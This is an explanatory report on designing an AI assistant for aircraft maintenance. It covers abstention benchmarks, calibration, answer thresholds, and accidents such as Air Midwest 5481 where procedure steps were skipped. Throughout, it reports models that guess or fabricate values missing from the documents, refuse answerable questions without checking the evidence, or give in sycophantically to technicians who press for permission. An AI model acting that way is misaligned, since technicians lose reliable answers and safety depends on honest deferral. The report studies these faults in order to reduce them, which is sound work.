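In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify why they should not answer a question. They took questions that models could answer and introduced a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguous word. The models then had to answer or choose a code for the reason they couldn't. When each question came with one passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score by any model was only 47.4%. Models often chose "missing information" when the problem was ambiguity.

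An assistant sometimes declines to answer a question and then answers it anyway. *MARO* (2026) calls this partial abstention, a term from an earlier survey. For example, the assistant might write, "The manual gives no torque for this nut, but 75 inch-pounds is typical." A technician in a hurry may use that number, so operators should count such a reply as an answer.

A clarifying question can also be useless if it asks for the wrong information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes that many training methods produce generic refusals or follow-up questions without checking their quality. It describes a way to train models to decline and to identify what is missing.

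### Is the retrieved text enough?

Before the model answers, software can check whether the search found enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and the University of California San Diego, defines retrieved text as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text.

The checker doesn't need to know the right answer, so it can run on live questions:

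1. The software gives a language model the question and the retrieved passages.
2. The model judges whether the passages contain everything needed for a definite answer.
3. If they do, the assistant goes on to answer. If not, it searches again or abstains.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A smaller, cheaper checker could process only about 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers split long texts into pieces and counted the whole text as sufficient if any piece was.

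This definition would let some unsafe maintenance answers through. Text can be sufficient even if it is wrong, so a page from an old revision can qualify. The piece-by-piece method could approve a torque table without the note prohibiting its use. Text can also be sufficient when the question is ambiguous. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count the text as sufficient because it covers both readings. By the same reasoning, a page with torques for Models A and B would pass even if the assistant didn't know which model the technician had. Operators therefore need separate checks for revision and applicability.

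A maintenance operator can reasonably have the assistant abstain whenever the documents don't contain enough information to answer. Joren and colleagues advise against this rule because the models they tested still got 35% to 62% of such questions right, some from memory and some by lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions. Those correct answers matter little in maintenance, where a value that isn't in the documents is a fabrication even if it is correct.

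The check matters because retrieved text can make a model more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that change is desirable, since the text made more questions answerable. But all the models gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

### How sure is the model?

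A model can misread a page that contains the answer, so the assistant also needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

One way to estimate the model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to tokens as it writes. The software can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer or look only at those in a torque value. If "75" had a probability of 55% and "90" had 40%, the assistant should be cautious. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model with high confidence in a range may split its probability between "450 to 500" and "between 450 and 500", which makes its confidence look lower than it is.

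Repeated sampling avoids that problem. The software asks the model the same question perhaps 20 times, with some randomness, and groups answers that mean the same thing. If 14 of the 20 answers give 75 inch-pounds, the confidence is 70%. In a variation Joren and colleagues used, the model writes 20 answers and then judges several times whether an answer is correct, without seeing the right one. The share of "correct" verdicts is the confidence score. Neither method catches an error that the model makes every time, as often happened in Humanity's First Exam.

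It is cheaper to ask the model for its confidence directly. For models that charge for each use, the researchers asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and kept the more probable one. They then combined this confidence, *p*, with the result of the sufficiency check, *s*, which is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*p* + *b*₂*s*))

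The software learns the three *b* values from questions with known answers, and the assistant abstains when P(wrong) is too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of one set of Wikipedia questions, its answers were over 5% more accurate with the sufficiency check added than with confidence alone. Adding the check made no difference for a smaller model on a harder set.

A second model can also check the draft answer. It receives the question, the passages and the draft, and checks whether the passages support the answer and whether the answer fits what the technician reported. The check for fit is needed to catch forced mapping.

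The checker should probably be a different model from the one that wrote the answer. When Muhamed and colleagues had models review model-written test questions, the reviewing models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, approving a smaller share of its own questions than of other models'. Agreement among the reviewing models was also poor, so an operator should compare a checking model's verdicts with those of experienced technicians before relying on it.

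### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Once each answer has a confidence score, the operator can set a threshold and have the assistant withhold every answer below it. **Coverage** is then the share of questions the assistant answers, and **selective risk** is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose the assistant drafts ten answers. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Draft answer | With a 50% threshold | With a 90% threshold |
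|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | Given | Given |
| 97% | Right | Given | Given |
| 95% | Right | Given | Given |
| 92% | Right | Given | Given |
| 88% | Wrong | Given | Withheld |
| 80% | Right | Given | Withheld |
| 72% | Right | Given | Withheld |
| 65% | Wrong | Given | Withheld |
| 55% | Right | Given | Withheld |
| 40% | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld |

With the 50% threshold, the assistant answers nine questions and gets two wrong, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 2/9, or 22%. With the 90% threshold, it answers four and gets them all right. Coverage falls to 40% and selective risk to zero, but the assistant also withholds three correct answers.

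A threshold is only as good as the model's calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. In the table, average confidence is 78% but only 70% of the answers are right, so the model is slightly overconfident. A common measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts *n* answers into groups with similar confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

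where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*. Perfect calibration gives 0.

The models tested in *RefusalBench* were poorly calibrated. Their calibration error was 0.41 to 0.58 when they answered and 0.23 to 0.52 when they refused. They gave more than 73% of their responses the maximum confidence, but their accuracy was only 40% to 69%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering does little for such a model, because its right and wrong answers mostly have the same score. These models were from 2025 or earlier and reported their own confidence, and newer models may do better. An operator can check a model by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on questions about the operator's own manuals.

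### When is an answer worth the risk?

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer gain 1 and a wrong answer cost *c*, and suppose for now that abstaining gains and costs nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected result of giving it is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. That means *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, or

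*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 99 times as much.

For the ten answers above, the 50% threshold scores 7 − 2 = 5 points when *c* is 1, and the 90% threshold scores 4. When *c* is 9, the 50% threshold scores 7 − 18 = −11, while the 90% threshold still scores 4.

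Abstaining isn't really free, because a technician who gets no answer may work from memory. If abstaining costs *a*, the assistant should answer when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > −*a*, which gives

*p* > (*c* − *a*) / (1 + *c*).

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9 (*c* = 9), and every technician who gets no answer works from memory, remembering the torque correctly 80% of the time. The expected score for abstaining is then 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so the penalty for abstaining, *a*, is 1. This lowers the confidence the assistant needs before answering from 90%, the threshold when abstaining scores 0, to 80%. The assistant should therefore answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the technician's memory.

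The threshold rises if the technician instead opens the manual and finds the right value. The technician still gains 1, less perhaps 0.2 for the time spent looking. Abstaining is then worth 0.8, so *a* is −0.8 and the threshold is 98%. If a share *w* of technicians work from memory and the rest use the manual, the threshold is 0.98 − 0.18*w*, or 89% when half do each.

This is a strong reason to link to the right page whenever the assistant withholds an answer. If more technicians open the manual because of the link, abstaining does less harm and the operator can set a higher threshold. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody seems to have published measurements of what technicians do after an assistant declines. Since many already skip the manual on familiar jobs, some would probably rely on memory.

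The harm an error can cause differs between tasks, so the airline's engineers should set *c* separately for each group of tasks. The formula applies only when the assistant has low confidence in an answer that the documents contain. If the documents don't contain the answer, the assistant should abstain regardless of its confidence. If the technician hasn't named the aircraft model, asking for it takes a few seconds.

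### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who doesn't trust the model's confidence as a probability can still use it to rank answers. Conformal methods use test results to set a threshold that limits how often the assistant will be wrong, even if the model is badly calibrated.

The operator collects *n* questions with known answers, runs the assistant on them and chooses a limit α, the largest acceptable share of questions that get a wrong answer. For each possible threshold, let *k* be the number of test questions that get a wrong answer. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

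(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 test questions and a limit of 2%, *k* can be at most 9. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 2%, averaged over the possible sets of test questions. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 test questions and a threshold at which none of them got a wrong answer.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. If the assistant answers 40% of all questions, and answers 2% of all questions incorrectly, then 5% of its answers are wrong.

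The guarantee also requires the test questions to resemble the ones technicians will ask. A new aircraft type, a large revision of the manual, or a test with too few questions about confusing passages can invalidate it. Because the guarantee is an average, the assistant could stay within 2% overall while being wrong about torque values much more often. An operator can reduce this risk by setting a separate threshold for torque questions and testing enough of them to support it.

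### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers' own tests encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes *c* zero in the formula above, so a model scores best by answering even when it has very little chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search fails still scores better by guessing.

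The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This deduction comes from solving the break-even formula for *c*. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.

The argument shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of models' guessing this scoring causes. Even so, an airline that chooses a model by accuracy alone may pick the one that guesses most, so its own test should deduct points for wrong answers.

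*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models answer questions that have no definite answer. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used more than 35,000 such questions. Some lacked necessary information, some rested on a false assumption, and some had answers that had changed since the model's training.

The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of these questions on average, and GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Size made little difference for Llama 3.1, which scored 66%, 64% and 68% in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These figures may overstate how well the models would perform in maintenance, because the judging instructions could count an approximate answer with a disclaimer as abstention, and a technician might use that answer.

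Models trained to reason at length did worse. The rate fell from 66% to 46% for a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 and from 71% to 43% for one of Qwen2.5. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at abstaining, although they detected early in their reasoning that information was missing.

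Results were close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed every detail about the patient. A torque question that doesn't name the aircraft is similar, so an assistant should get the serial number from the job record or a required field rather than rely on the model to notice that it is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often, with little increase in needless refusals, when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was underspecified. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but an operator can easily try it.

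### Needless refusals

The same model can seem too willing to answer in one test and too quick to refuse in another. In *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o answered about 31% of the questions it should have declined, and most models rarely refused needlessly. In the single-passage part of *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined but refused over 60% of those it should have answered.

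The test design probably explains much of the difference. *RefusalBench* gave models a list of refusal codes, which may have encouraged them to refuse. Its answerable questions also had small flaws that a competent model should have resolved. Models would probably refuse ordinary questions less often. Models that were less likely to answer when they should have refused tended to refuse needlessly more often, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates.

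Newer models also differ widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and both versions had an option to abstain. The table covers five of the models. The values in its last column are approximate and derived from the published rates.

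| Model | Abstained when the right answer was there | Chose a wrong answer when it wasn't | Share of answers right when the right answer was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 58% |

The models had to answer from memory, without documents, so many of the refusals in the first column may have been sensible. It is more worrying that abstention rose by only five percentage points on average when the right answer was removed. This resembles a search that misses the right page and returns several similar ones, and a model that then picks the closest match is doing something like forced mapping. One weakness of the dataset is that software wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

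*EarthRecord* (2026) tested a setup closer to a document-grounded assistant, because the models could look up satellite images and maps as evidence. Twelve questions had no answer in the evidence, and each model tried them three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5.

Some of the models that handled missing evidence well also refused answerable questions. On 41 questions that needed a map, with three attempts per question, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of attempts and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. These percentages correspond to the following counts.

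| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |

If abstaining carries no penalty, the two models are equally good when 50 − *c* = 88 − 25*c*, where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. This gives a *c* of about 1.6, and the cautious model is better at any higher value. A wrong torque on a safety-critical part is far above 1.6, though technicians might stop using an assistant that declines more than half of their questions.

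Many of the refusals came before the model had looked properly. On a wider set of questions about recognizing features, GPT-6 Astra and two similar models usually abstained after using their tools two or three times, mostly without viewing an image. When they answered, they typically used the tools five to ten times. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time, so the evidence was available for at least those 12. An operator could reduce such refusals by requiring the assistant to open the most promising pages and try a second search before it declines.

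### Tests on technical documents

The test closest to aircraft maintenance comes from the University of Southampton. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering*, by Silva, Marsh and colleagues, describes 80 questions that experienced engineers wrote from NASA reports, accident reports and patents. Half can't be answered from the supplied text, but the engineers made those questions relate to the text so that a model couldn't reject them just for being off topic.

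GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had trouble declining to answer questions that the text didn't answer. They often responded with something from the text that was close to an answer but wrong. Sometimes they gave a sensible answer that wasn't in the text, apparently from their training. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy by about 5% to 10% on average, with the clearest gains on the unanswerable questions.

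The basic prompt may have contributed to the failures. It restricted the models to answering from the text but, as printed, didn't include an option to decline. The results are also preliminary and the models are several generations old, so the test is more useful as a pattern for writing unanswerable questions than as a measure of current models.

Later tests on technical material also found mixed results:

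- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test based on Korean industrial standards, with an option to abstain. The developer's own model came only fourth of six on answerable questions but led overall, because its rivals guessed on the unanswerable ones. The developer also designed the test, which is a reason for caution about the ranking.
- Signé and colleagues let their quoting system write "No answer" to questions about aeronautics and space. With Llama 3.1 and several passages, it correctly judged whether a question was answerable 83.2% of the time, so it was wrong about one question in six.
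- In the flowchart test by Gil de Avalle and colleagues, models correctly abstained on 27.4% to 81.3% of reports that the procedure didn't cover.

None of these tests uses real maintenance manuals to cover all three reasons to abstain, but an operator could build one that does. Experts would write ordinary questions whose answers are in the manual, and the operator would run each in three versions. The first would be unchanged. For the second, the operator would remove the page with the answer from the index but leave similar pages in place. The third would leave out the aircraft model when the answer depends on it. Refusals in the first version would be needless, and direct answers in the other two would be missed abstentions. The operator should also check that each abstention gives the right reason.

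## What should it say when the technician wants to depart from the procedure?

A technician who asks "Can I skip this check?" wants permission. Occasionally the documents allow a departure, for example by listing an alternative part or limiting a step to certain aircraft. If they don't, the assistant has no authority to say yes, but answering only "no" leaves the technician with the same problem. The assistant should show the requirement, say that the documents allow no exception, and pass the question to someone who can approve one.

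### Air Midwest Flight 5481

On January 8, 2003, a Beechcraft 1900D, a 19-seat turboprop, crashed just after takeoff from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the pilots could not push the nose down. The aircraft's load was too far back, and its elevator (the hinged tail surface that tips the nose up or down) could move down only about half as far as it should. Neither problem alone would have made the aircraft uncontrollable.

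The elevator problem came from a maintenance check two nights earlier in Huntington, West Virginia. A mechanic found that the elevator's control cables were too slack. The work card referred to the manual, which covered adjusting cable tension only as part of a 25-step procedure for rigging the whole elevator system.

The mechanic had rigged controls on other aircraft types but never on a 1900D. A quality assurance inspector was giving the mechanic on-the-job training, while also training someone else and inspecting an engine. The mechanic and the inspector discussed which steps to leave out, and they omitted all or part of nine steps that applied.

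| Step | What it required | Why they left it out |
|---|---|---|
| c | Remove cockpit seats and floorboards to reach the front of the system | The inspector said it was unnecessary, and a small panel gave access |
| f | Set the length of a rod behind the control column | They thought it was only for replacing cables |
| g | Set the stops that limit elevator travel | The mechanic didn't think a tension adjustment required measuring travel |
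| h, i, j | Check the clearances and contact order of other stops | They thought these were only for replacing cables |
| n (part) | Release the cable tension first | The mechanic could tighten the cables without doing so |
| s | Inspect the rollers that support the control column | They thought it was only for replacing cables |
| u | Calibrate the flight recorder's pitch sensor | The mechanic thought it unnecessary, and the inspector thought the aircraft had no recorder |

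The inspector told investigators that the manufacturer probably didn't intend mechanics to do the whole procedure just to adjust tension, and that mechanics hadn't done so in the past. Anyone using the procedure already had to judge which steps were relevant, because some clearly didn't apply. Two were about autopilot cables, and this aircraft had no autopilot. Another involved removing the passenger floor to reach fittings that are elsewhere on this model.

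Step u, the flight recorder calibration, would probably have revealed the mistake. It required the mechanic to set the elevator to eight positions, starting at 14 degrees down, and this elevator could move only about 7 degrees down. But a technician told to calibrate a flight recorder has little reason to see the step as a check on the elevator.

The later checks missed the problem too. The mechanic moved the controls from the cockpit with nobody watching the tail, and the inspector moved the elevator by hand and judged its travel acceptable. The aircraft then made nine flights without any crew reporting a problem.

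Neither the mechanic nor the inspector had the authority to skip a step. Air Midwest's manual required FAA approval for any deviation from the written procedure, and the Huntington station had no way to get that approval during the night shift.

### What could an assistant have told the mechanic?

If the mechanic had asked an assistant which rigging steps were necessary to correct the tension, it could easily have listed the steps that mention tension and left out the flight recorder step. Every step listed would have come from the procedure, and the answer would have reinforced what the inspector already believed.

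With access to the aircraft's equipment records, an assistant could have given a better reply:

> The manual has no separate procedure for adjusting elevator cable tension. The adjustment is part of the rigging procedure in section 27-30-02, which has no provision for skipping steps when only the tension is low. Steps a, d and w don't apply to this aircraft, but step u does because the aircraft has an F1000 flight recorder. To skip any other step, you need an approved deviation, obtained through Air Midwest maintenance control. Until you have one, the aircraft must not be released with the procedure unfinished.

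The reply separates steps that don't apply from steps the technician considers unnecessary. Documents and equipment records can show whether a step applies. An assistant that insisted on all 25 steps would have been wrong about the autopilot, and technicians would have had good reason to ignore it.

Nobody can know whether this reply would have prevented the crash. The mechanic and inspector were confident, so they might not have asked. If they had asked, the inspector might have overruled the assistant, but the mechanic would at least have learned that the aircraft had a flight recorder.

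### Violation or necessary adaptation?

Accounts of the mechanic's and inspector's conduct differ. The NTSB concluded that the two "did not diligently follow" the procedure and so missed a step that would probably have prevented the accident. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the FAA investigated the mechanic, the inspector and the foreman and found no violation of its regulations. *The Impact of Human Factors and Maintenance Documentation on Aviation Safety* (Zimmermann and Mendonca, 2021) treats the case as a misunderstanding of the procedure.

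One view treats departures mainly as violations to prevent. A procedure can contain protections whose purpose the technician can't see, so nobody should drop a step on their own judgment. Step u strongly supports this view, so the NTSB wanted the FAA to watch more closely whether airline mechanics follow every step.

The other school sees many departures as necessary adaptation. No procedure covers every situation, and technicians have to do the job with the time, tools and people available. Parker interviewed 12 supervisors at a Canadian aircraft operator for *The Performance of Work as Viewed by Team Leaders* (2010) and concluded that safety depends on both standard procedures and some freedom to adapt them.

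One of Parker's cases shows why following the instructions may not be enough. Three engineers replaced an electric trim servo, a motor that adjusts the elevator's trim. These servos could arrive wired to run backwards, but the instruction to check the wiring was in drawings for first-time installation, which an engineer doing a replacement had little reason to open. The engineer who tested the new servo followed the manual and checked that it ran smoothly, but didn't check which way it moved the trim. That engineer had learned about the wiring problem in training 25 years earlier, but this didn't prevent the mistake. The pilots discovered the fault on a test flight.

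In another case, engineers combined several checks on a business jet to save time. They left switches on the landing gear disconnected and unsecured, and when they moved the gear, one switch hit another part, breaking the switch and damaging the part. Following the separate procedures would have avoided this risk.

Supporters of the adaptation view object that accident investigators study only jobs that went wrong, but departures are also common on ordinary jobs (about a third in the European survey).

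A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the share of ordinary jobs with a departure and *a* the share among jobs that lead to a safety event. If events are rare, a departure multiplies the chance of one by about

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

If *b* is 34% and *a* is anywhere in the FAA reviewers' range of 40.5% to 87%, the result is between 1.3 and 13. This range is only illustrative, because the two sources define departures differently and a higher rate wouldn't prove causation.

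Defenders of the violation view can reasonably reply that a shortcut can work many times before it causes harm. The inspector at Huntington remembered earlier adjustments made without the full procedure, and the misrigged aircraft flew nine times. The European survey is also weak evidence that the departures were necessary, because the most common reasons, according to Parker, were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%).

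The view that departures are violations is more convincing when a technician is deciding whether to skip a step, because neither the technician nor a language model can reliably tell which step contains a hidden check. The view that departures are adaptations is more useful to the employer afterwards. *Procedural Compliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) tells technicians to follow instructions exactly as written, but it also reports that only 16% to 34% of failures to do so are deliberate, and it advises employers to fix the conditions behind these failures.

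### Who can approve a departure?

The right person depends on the request and on the country's rules. The table gives typical answers for an airline.

| What the technician says | What the assistant can look up | Who may be able to approve an exception |
|---|---|---|
| "May I skip this check?" | Whether the step applies to this aircraft | The airline's engineers and managers, under its maintenance manual |
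| "The tool is missing." | Whether the organization has an approved alternative | The organization, under a procedure agreed with the aviation authority |
| "Can I use another part?" | Approved alternatives in the parts catalog and service bulletins | The airline's engineering department or the manufacturer |
| "The manual is wrong." | Newer revisions and temporary corrections | The author of the instruction, or the organization within limits |
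| "Everyone does it another way." | Whether anyone has approved that way | The airline's engineers and managers |

A similar-looking part can be dangerous. In 1990, the windscreen of a British Airways BAC 1-11 blew out at 17,300 feet and the captain was sucked halfway out. A maintenance manager had fitted it with 90 bolts, 84 of which were too narrow. The specified bolts were out of stock, so he had matched replacements by eye, against the stores supervisor's advice. The previous bolts were also the wrong type, so even a perfect match would have repeated an error. An assistant could have given the manager the right part number, but he had already ignored the supervisor's advice.

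Under UK rules, an organization must record inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous instructions in its internal safety reporting system and notify their author. The CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(c) Maintenance data* adds that the organization should keep a record of that message until the author has clarified the problem. Reporting the problem doesn't give the technician permission to use a workaround in the meantime.

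A technician most clearly needs to stop and report when two parts of a manual disagree. In August 2003, another Beechcraft 1900D crashed near Yarmouth, Massachusetts, on its first flight after work on its elevator trim, killing both pilots. The manual's drawing showed a cable drum the wrong way round. The FAA concluded that the written steps were correct, but that a mechanic who used only the drawings could make the trim work in reverse. The NTSB found evidence that the trim on this aircraft was reversed. An assistant that notices such a conflict should show both the text and the drawing and tell the technician to stop, because choosing the likelier version would hide the error.

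A UK organization may itself modify a maintenance instruction, but the UK CAA requires it to show that the result is at least as good as the original and to inform the instruction's author. This permission doesn't cover the engineering design of repairs or modifications.

The CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(d) Maintenance data* gives technicians a legal way to adapt a procedure. The technician who proposes a change should demonstrate it to the organization's compliance staff, who may also need a risk assessment before approving it for use. The organization should use modified instructions only if they achieve the original purpose more practically or efficiently, if the original instructions can't achieve it, or if they involve alternative tools. Changes that affect certain critical design limits need separate design approval.

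**Getting a one-time exception.** Maintenance staff often call a one-time exception an engineering concession. It covers a specific departure, perhaps on one aircraft. In the US, the airline's managers and engineers decide on it under the airline's manual. For Europe, the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2021) advises that a deviation requires new approved data, normally from the holder of the aircraft's design approval.

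The CAA's *145.A.40 Equipment and tools* requires a maintenance organization to use any tool the manufacturer specifies, unless the CAA has agreed to an alternative through the organization's procedures. A technician who asks about a missing torque wrench may therefore need only a list of approved equivalents, which the operator could load into the assistant.

**Asking the manufacturer.** *Aircraft Design* (2013), by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of companies and officials, describes the secure message systems that manufacturers run for airlines. One scheme sorts messages by whether a reply is due within 24 hours, in one to three days, or later. A correction that isn't urgent may take three to six months to appear in the manual.

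None of these times helps a mechanic much at 3 a.m. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found a better practice at one operator, where mechanics who have trouble with a task stop and call a 24-hour engineering group. They call partly because the engineers send back a fix and the paperwork fairly quickly.

### What a useful deferral contains

A deferral should include the relevant text, what is missing from it, whom to ask, and what must not proceed in the meantime. The sample reply to the Huntington mechanic has all four, but it would have failed because the station couldn't get approval at night. Operators therefore need to give the assistant a contact list for each shift and check that someone answers. If nobody can approve a departure before morning, the reply should tell the technician that they can either finish the procedure or keep the aircraft on the ground.

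"Stop work" can also be too vague, because the technician may already have disconnected a control cable or removed a panel. The deferral should name the step that has to wait and quote any instructions for leaving the aircraft in a safe condition. In Parker's landing-gear case, the operator's manual required disconnected parts to have a tag or flag visible from outside the aircraft. The engineers hadn't secured the switches, and a reminder of that requirement when they paused might have prompted them to check.

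The assistant can save more time by drafting the message to engineering. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommends that reports to manufacturers include:

- the aircraft model and serial number;
- the document, task number and exact step;
- the part number;
- a detailed description of the problem, with photos if they help;
- whether it affects flight safety, and why;
- whether the aircraft is grounded; and
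- a proposed correction.

Software can copy the aircraft and document details from the job record. The technician should write or confirm the description, because a model might turn "the pin doesn't fit" into a diagnosis that nobody has made.

If the assistant refuses without naming someone to contact, the technician has to find that person, which can be difficult. AviationPros' *Improving Communication about Technical Publications* lists common complaints from technicians, including that they don't know whom to call about a confusing document and don't want to look stupid. A technician like this may well ask a colleague or improvise, though there seem to be no measurements of how often this happens after an assistant refuses.

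### When the technician presses for a yes

Technicians may argue with a deferral, and language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. The flowchart test by Gil de Avalle and colleagues couldn't measure sycophancy because its scripted technicians never argued.

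A model can give in to the technician without openly changing its answer. It might write, "I can't authorize this, but those steps mainly matter when you replace the cables." This is the partial abstention described earlier, and it would have supported the wrong decision at Huntington.

Claims of expertise shouldn't change the reply. The assistant usually can't verify them, and even a true claim may be irrelevant. The Huntington inspector really was an inspector but had no authority to drop steps. Instead, an operator can have the software require the reference number of an approved deviation and look it up. If the software finds a current approval for that aircraft and task, the assistant can show the approved text.

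New facts are harder to handle because they should sometimes change the answer. A technician who reports that the aircraft has no autopilot may be right that a step doesn't apply. But the inspector could have told an assistant just as confidently that there was no flight recorder, when one was easy to see in the cargo compartment. The assistant should check the claim against the equipment records before it marks a step as not applicable. If the records are missing or disagree with the technician, it should ask someone to inspect the aircraft.

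Operators can test for sycophancy by asking for the same unauthorized departure from the procedure several times. The first request would be neutral, and later ones would add that the aircraft leaves in 20 minutes, that the technician has 30 years of experience, or that everyone does it this way. One version should include a false claim about the aircraft. Operators would count how often the assistant approves the departure or hints that it is harmless. The test should also include an approved departure, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing everything.

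### Could logged questions help correct manuals?

If many technicians ask to skip the same step, the step may be badly written, impractical or hard to understand. Participants at the FAA workshop described by Avers and colleagues proposed using voluntary reports to find specific faults in manuals. Questions to an assistant could add evidence from technicians who don't file reports.

Raw counts would be misleading, because technicians do some jobs far more often than others. Suppose technicians question one step 20 times in 1,000 jobs and another 6 times in 30 jobs. The rate is 2% for the first step and 20% for the second. Even rates would miss people who take a familiar shortcut without asking. The Huntington inspector saw nothing unusual in adjusting the tension without the full procedure, so a log might not have recorded the habit.

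Technicians would also have reason to worry about who reads the log. A question such as "Can I skip step g?" could become evidence against someone who then signed off the job without doing that step. An analysis of nearly 900 closed FAA enforcement cases from 2010 found that more than 850 actions were against mechanics, and over a third of the violations involved failing to use the proper documentation. Nobody seems to have measured whether logging would stop technicians from asking an assistant, but it could plausibly discourage the questions that matter most.

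Removing names from the log helps only a little at a small station. Seven maintenance workers were on duty at Huntington that night, so the time and aircraft would have narrowed down who asked a question to a few people. An airline could give the people who write its manuals only monthly totals for each step, and keep the original questions away from supervisors. It should tell technicians in advance who can see the log and whether the airline can use it to discipline them. It can't promise complete secrecy, because an investigator might obtain the records after an accident.

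The assistant could offer to turn a question into a safety report and let the technician read it before sending, which would make clear when a private question becomes a formal record. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team notes that mechanics are less likely to suggest changes if their earlier suggestions had no effect, and recommends telling them how the organization resolved the problem. The assistant could do this the next time the technician opens the procedure.
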